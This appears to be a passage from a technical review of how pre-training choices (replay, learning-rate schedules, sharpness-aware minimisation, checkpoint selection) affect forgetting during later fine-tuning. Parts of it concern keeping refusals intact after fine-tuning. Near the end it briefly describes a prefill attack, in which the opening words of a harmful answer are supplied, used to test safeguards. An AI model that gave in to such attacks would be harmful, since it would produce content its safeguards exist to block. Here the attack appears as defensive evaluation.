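Usually, 1% replay is enough to protect general ability. Replay is also a sensible first choice for teaching a finished model something new from little data. Kotha and Liang used it when fine-tuning Llama models with 8 billion weights, and improved web navigation by up to 4.5%, from 32.9% accuracy, and question answering in Basque by up to 2%. Meta hasn't released Llama's pre-training data, so they replayed public text of a similar kind.

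A skill learned in post-training is protected well enough from later fine-tuning if the person doing that fine-tuning has some of the original examples and mixes them in, as Minder and colleagues did to preserve refusals. A developer who can't count on this can still try dropout during post-training.

Early exposure to fine-tuning data makes the most sense for a developer who releases a model for strangers to fine-tune, but at commercial scale it is hard to make that data a large enough share of the corpus. The 3.4 billion tokens of example dialogues used for Olmo Hybrid would make up about 0.02% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, whereas the smallest full music dataset in Feng and colleagues' experiments made up 0.3%. Reaching 0.3% would take about 13 passes through the dialogues. Baek and colleagues' 2% models made that many passes through their specialised data, with good results.

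## Choosing the optimiser so that later fine-tuning does less damage

Developers can also reduce forgetting during later fine-tuning by changing the optimiser or learning-rate schedule used in pre-training, without changing the training data. The settings that produce the best base model often don't produce the best fine-tuned one. In small models, a different pre-training optimiser prevented most of the forgetting in the best case. In a model with a billion weights, the benefit was smaller, but a short stretch of mid-training was enough to achieve it. Nearly all of this evidence concerns general ability rather than safeguards such as refusals.

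### When longer pre-training gives a worse assistant

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pre-training of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. The base model kept improving until the end of the run, at 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of rated conversations, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower on following instructions and 2% lower on school science questions than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. Overall it was about as good as a version trained on 1.5 trillion, half as much text. Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining, a strong term for drops this small.

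Longer pre-training doesn't always harm the new skill. When the same checkpoints were trained to answer questions about images, their performance on that task kept improving with longer pre-training, but they also forgot more of what they could do before.

A 7-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens showed no such decline. But that is only about 430 tokens per weight, whereas OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2,500. Nobody has shown that the decline depends on this ratio, but if it does, a 7-billion-weight model would begin to decline at around 17 trillion tokens, fewer than the roughly 22 trillion used for K2-Horizon's model of that size.

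The OLMo-1B result also has a confound. All the checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had both more training and a lower learning rate. Springer and colleagues therefore pre-trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and let the learning rate fall to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise raised perplexity on web text more in models pre-trained on more tokens. At first, the noisy model still improved with longer pre-training, because the base model's gains exceeded the extra damage from noise. Beyond a certain number of tokens, the extra damage was larger and the noisy model got worse. With more noise, this turning point came at fewer tokens.

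Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. In practice, a developer would choose the learning rate that works best for the new task, which might be smaller for a long-trained model. Springer and colleagues chose the rate this way for a 30-million-weight model on six tasks. Performance still eventually got worse with longer pre-training, on general text in four of the six tasks and on the task itself in two. A learning rate below the best one can postpone the damage, but the model then learns less of the new task.

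*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) gives partial support. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, loss on similar conversations kept falling with longer pre-training, while loss on a different set of conversations levelled off or rose slightly. The behaviour of the longer-trained models also depended more on the fine-tuning dataset. In direct comparisons, though, assistants made from late checkpoints won about half the time against the one made from the final checkpoint, so here the extra pre-training had little effect on chat quality.

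Springer and colleagues explain the growing sensitivity with a two-layer linear network like Feng and colleagues'. The network learns its weakest features last, and fine-tuning can only disturb features it has learned. Suppose a weak feature should have strength 1 for web text and 3 for the fine-tuning task. If pre-training stops before the network learns the feature, its strength stays at 0, which adds 1² = 1 to the error on web text. If pre-training continues until the network learns it, fine-tuning moves its strength from 1 to 3, which adds (3 − 1)² = 4. The extra pre-training makes the final model worse on web text whenever the task needs the feature at more than twice its pre-trained strength.

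In Feng and colleagues' version of this network, learning more features early protected a skill. This is compatible with the present result, because the specialised features in their network were inactive in the later training data, while the fine-tuning task here uses every feature.

### Distance and curvature

Fine-tuning moves the weights away from their pre-trained values. The model loses more general ability the further the weights move and the more steeply the pre-training loss rises in that direction. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) formalise this with a standard approximation in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*.

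Take the straight line from the pre-trained weights to the fine-tuned ones, and let f(d) be the pre-training loss at distance d along it. For small d,

f(d) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)·d + ½·f″(0)·d²

The first derivative f′(0) is the slope at the pre-trained weights. After long pre-training the slope is close to zero, because otherwise the optimiser could still lower the loss easily, so the middle term drops out. The second derivative f″(0) is the curvature, the rate at which the slope steepens. Forgetting is the rise in loss, f(d) − f(0), which leaves

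forgetting ≈ ½ · distance² · curvature

If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance of 0.5 in a direction with curvature 4, forgetting is ½ × 0.5² × 4 = 0.5. With curvature 0.8, the same move causes forgetting of only 0.1. Halving the distance would also cut forgetting to a quarter, but the model might then learn less of the new task. Researchers look for flat regions of the loss because lower curvature lets the weights move just as far with less forgetting.

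The approximation holds only near the starting point. Watts and colleagues compared it with the measured loss of models fine-tuned on StarCoder, a code dataset. It was accurate at low fine-tuning learning rates and after short pre-training. At high learning rates, or after long pre-training, it usually predicted far more forgetting than they measured. It is therefore a rough upper limit on forgetting, and a loose one for the most overtrained models.

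Curvature also depends on how a network's weights are scaled across its layers. A two-layer network that multiplies its input by a and then by b gives the same output with a = 1 and b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1. With a squared error and an input of 1, the curvature in the direction of b is 2a², which is 2 in the first case and 200 in the second. A low curvature figure is therefore meaningful only if it covers the directions in which fine-tuning moves the weights, and a developer doesn't know those directions during pre-training.

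### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for flat regions directly. Instead of the loss at the current weights, it minimises the worst loss within a small distance ρ of them:

min_θ max_{‖ε‖ ≤ ρ} L(θ + ε)

This is adversarial training applied to the weights. Finding the exact worst point would take too long, so SAM estimates it with one gradient. Each training step goes as follows:

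1. The program calculates the gradient of the loss at the current weights.
2. It moves the weights a distance ρ uphill, in the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
3. It calculates a second gradient at this worse point.
4. It returns to the original weights and uses the second gradient to update them.

For small ρ, the loss at the uphill point is roughly L(θ) + ρ·‖∇L(θ)‖, so SAM in effect penalises steep slopes. Because batches of text differ, the weights are always slightly away from the bottom of a valley. At a distance of 0.1 from the bottom, the slope is 0.4 if the curvature is 4 and 0.08 if it is 0.8. The penalty therefore favours the flatter valley even when both are equally deep.

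The second gradient roughly doubles the cost of a step. Using SAM throughout Olmo 3's pre-training would turn 47 days into about 94.

### High learning rates and short decays

A higher learning rate has a similar effect and costs nothing extra. Take a valley with loss ½κx², where κ is the curvature and x the distance from the bottom. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to

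x − ηκx = (1 − ηκ)·x

At a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, each step halves the distance and lands on the other side. At a curvature of 25, each step lands one and a half times as far out, so the weights leave the valley. They can settle only where the curvature is below 2/η, which is 20 in this case. In real networks, the highest curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches about this limit and then stays there. (AdamW, the optimiser most developers use, rescales each weight's step, so the exact limit differs.)

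Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training because this reduces the base model's loss. Lowering it to a tenth raises the limit on curvature tenfold, and the weights move into sharper regions of the loss surface, where fine-tuning then starts.

*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* tests what happens if the learning rate never falls. The researchers trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights, fine-tuned them all on the same mixture of instructions, and searched for the best fine-tuning learning rate for each. The table compares a constant learning rate with the best of the falling schedules, in percentage points of average benchmark score:

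| Model and training | Base model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, pre-training only | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B, pre-training only | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B, with mid-training | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B, with mid-training | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, then 500 billion of mid-training | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The constant learning rate gave a worse base model but a better fine-tuned model in all six comparisons. The gains are small, but they are consistent enough that luck is unlikely to explain them. Models trained with a falling learning rate had two to three times the average curvature of those trained with a constant one. Among the 1-billion-weight models, higher curvature went with lower scores after fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.71, from only a handful of models). These scores measure how good the fine-tuned model is, not how much it forgot. The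 results are still consistent with Kotha and Liang's request that developers release weights from before the learning rate's final decline.

Watts and colleagues measured forgetting directly in models with 60 million weights trained on 192 billion tokens. Raising the peak learning rate steadily improved the trade-off between learning code and keeping general ability, even past the value that gave the best base model. Shortening the final decline in the learning rate also helped. A decline over the last 20% of training gave the best base model, but the shortest they tried, 5%, gave the best trade-off after fine-tuning.

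Some of OLMo-1B's drop may come from the learning-rate schedule rather than the extra text, because its later checkpoints had lower learning rates, which on their own would make the weights more sensitive. The schedule can't be the only cause, because sensitivity also grew in the small models, which all finished at the same learning rate.

### Using SAM in pre-training

Watts and colleagues pre-trained models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights, some using AdamW and some using SAM. They then fine-tuned each on up to 10 million tokens of code, mathematics, instructions or text about music, at dozens of learning rates. Using many learning rates let them compare forgetting between models that had learned the new material equally well, as in Feng and colleagues' experiments.

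SAM gave a better trade-off at every model size and on all five fine-tuning datasets. In the most striking case, a 60-million-weight model was trained on 192 billion tokens. At the same loss on StarCoder, its loss on general text rose by 0.5 with AdamW and by 0.1 with SAM, which is 80% less forgetting. The benefit was smallest for Tulu 3, probably because those instructions resemble the pre-training text. The benefit also grew with longer pre-training, as expected if SAM counteracts the sensitivity that overtraining causes.

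SAM might have helped only by slowing training, since a model that has learned less is also less overtrained. To check this, Watts and colleagues compared 60-million-parameter models that had the same pre-training loss before fine-tuning. The SAM models still forgot less. On code, music and one of the mathematics datasets, the AdamW models' results after fine-tuning began to worsen once their pre-training loss fell to around 3.43, while the SAM models' results kept improving.

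They also measured the curvature along the direction in which fine-tuning had moved the weights. It was lower with SAM at every length of pre-training, and it fell steadily as the peak learning rate rose. They attribute the reduced forgetting to this lower curvature, not to smaller weight changes during fine-tuning. The measurements are good evidence for that mechanism, but the approximation fits long-trained models loosely, so other causes are possible.

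The main comparison gave SAM and AdamW the same number of training tokens, so SAM used about twice as much compute. A developer could instead use that compute to train with AdamW on twice as much text. This would probably increase forgetting in a model that is already overtrained, but it may well be a better choice than SAM for a model trained on few tokens per weight.

Using SAM only at the end avoids most of this problem. Watts and colleagues trained with AdamW until the learning rate began to fall, then used SAM for the last 10% of the run. This gave much of the benefit with about 10% more compute. On Olmo 3's schedule, that would add less than five days.

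### Fifty billion tokens of SAM

To test this on a larger model, they took OLMo-2-1B, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and mid-trained it on 50 billion more, once with AdamW and once with SAM. SAM doubles the compute for each step, but 50 billion tokens is little more than 1% of 4 trillion, so the total hardly changes. The two base models scored almost the same on ten standard tests, averaging 43.2 with AdamW and 42.9 with SAM. The researchers then fine-tuned both and compared how far the average fell, again choosing runs that had learned the new data equally well.

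| Later change to the model | Reduction in forgetting with SAM |
|---|---|
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Tulu 3 (instructions) | 35% |
| MusicPile (music) | None |
| 4-bit quantisation | 40% |

The music result is surprising because music was among the datasets where SAM had helped small models most. Watts and colleagues don't know why SAM failed here.

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, here 4 instead of 16, so that the model needs less memory. It shifts every weight slightly without any training, which makes it another test of sensitivity. The 40% comes mostly from one of the ten tests, GSM8K:

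| Optimiser in mid-training | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, 4-bit | Other nine tests, before | Other nine tests, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 44.0 | 21.6 | 43.1 | 40.8 |
| SAM | 42.5 | 35.2 | 43.0 | 41.2 |

On the other nine tests, the AdamW model lost 2.3 points on average and the SAM model lost 1.8, about a fifth less. Keeping most of a model's mathematical ability is valuable, but each optimiser had only one mid-training run, so chance could partly explain why the difference was large on one test and small on the rest. GSM8K also makes the MetaMath average harder to interpret, because training on mathematics problems should raise the GSM8K score, so the average combines forgetting with new learning.

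### SAM in fine-tuning protects something else

Language researchers first used SAM in fine-tuning, and for a different purpose. Bahri, Mobahi and Tay (2021), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization*, wanted better scores on the new task. They fine-tuned T5, a family of Google models that turn one text into another, with and without SAM. These are the average scores on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE:

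| Weights | Ordinary fine-tuning | With SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 77 million | 67.7 | 68.4 |
| 250 million | 75.3 | 78.5 |
| 800 million | 84.3 | 84.6 |
| 3 billion | 87.2 | 89.1 |

SAM also helped on questions the model had to answer from memory. For a model with 250 million weights, it raised the share of exactly right answers on one such test from 18.1% to 20.6%. The relative gain was often larger when the researchers used only part of the training data, which suggests that SAM reduced overfitting. They ran each experiment once and reported the best checkpoint for each task, so the smallest differences mean little.

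Bahri and colleagues also reduced the extra compute SAM needs from about 100% to about 25%, with little loss of quality, by calculating the uphill step from a quarter of each batch. If this works in pre-training too, using SAM for the last 10% of a run would add only 2% to 3% to the run's total compute.

The studies of SAM in fine-tuning didn't measure forgetting, and there is no particular reason to expect SAM to prevent it there. SAM steers training towards weights where small changes raise the training loss only slightly. In pre-training, that is the loss on general text, so later fine-tuning does less damage to the model's performance on general text. In fine-tuning, it is the loss on the new task. If that task uses film reviews, small changes to the weights may barely affect the loss on film reviews but can still sharply raise it on everything else.

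The same reasoning suggests using SAM in post-training. A developer who wants refusals to survive a customer's fine-tuning needs the loss on refusals to be flat, and SAM can flatten that loss only while the model is being trained to refuse. SAM in pre-training would protect general knowledge but not behaviour the model learns later. Neither Bahri and colleagues nor Watts and colleagues tested whether SAM in post-training makes refusals last.

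Some evidence suggests that flatness helps across a series of tasks. Watts and colleagues cite Mehta and colleagues (2023), who found that SAM improves methods for learning one task after another without forgetting. Watts and colleagues also tested SAM pre-training with elastic weight consolidation, a fine-tuning method that penalises changes to the weights that matter most for earlier material. Models pre-trained with SAM still had a better trade-off than those pre-trained with AdamW. Replay, another fine-tuning measure, might combine with SAM equally well, since it limits where the weights go rather than how much each change harms earlier performance.

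### Choosing a checkpoint by how well it tolerates change

If sensitivity grows during pre-training, the last checkpoint may not be the best one to fine-tune. A developer can estimate sensitivity without further training by adding noise to the weights of several checkpoints and measuring how much the loss rises. In Watts and colleagues' experiments, this test and fine-tuning gave the same results about which pre-training recipes were better. SAM, higher peak learning rates and shorter learning-rate declines all made models tolerate noise better and forget less.

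Noise is still an imperfect substitute for fine-tuning, because fine-tuning moves the weights in particular directions. *What a Weight Update Buys* found that preference training can change the outputs far more than noise of the same size. A checkpoint could therefore tolerate noise well but be fragile in the few directions in which fine-tuning moves the weights.

Random changes to a model's weights can also show how much it can improve. *Neural Thickets* (2026) tested 1,000 random changes on each of several Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. In the larger models, many of these changes improved performance on some task, usually while making another worse. They were common enough that trying changes at random and keeping the best ones worked as a form of post-training. This suggests that larger models are easier to adapt, which would fit the absence of overtraining in the 7-billion-weight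 OLMo. But larger models in a family often have fewer training tokens per weight, so size may not be the reason.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) chose checkpoints differently, using a set of small tests of how a model generalises. A checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens did better on these tests than one at 4.9 trillion. After post-training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, which was much higher than the later one. The researchers also gave the checkpoints general post-training with 49,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 safety examples, then supplied the opening words of a harmful answer, as Qi, Panda and colleagues had done. The 4.5-trillion-token checkpoint resisted this attack better than even the final pre-training and mid-training checkpoints. This is the only one of these experiments to test a safeguard,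 and it suggests that the choice of checkpoint can affect safeguards as well as general ability.

Comparing checkpoints after a round of supervised fine-tuning can miss differences that appear in later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* compared six versions of one partly trained model that differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pre-training. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the six were within about one point of each other on following instructions, refusing and general ability. Identical preference training or reinforcement learning then produced very different results. To choose well between two checkpoints, a developer may have to run the later stages on both, at least on a small scale.
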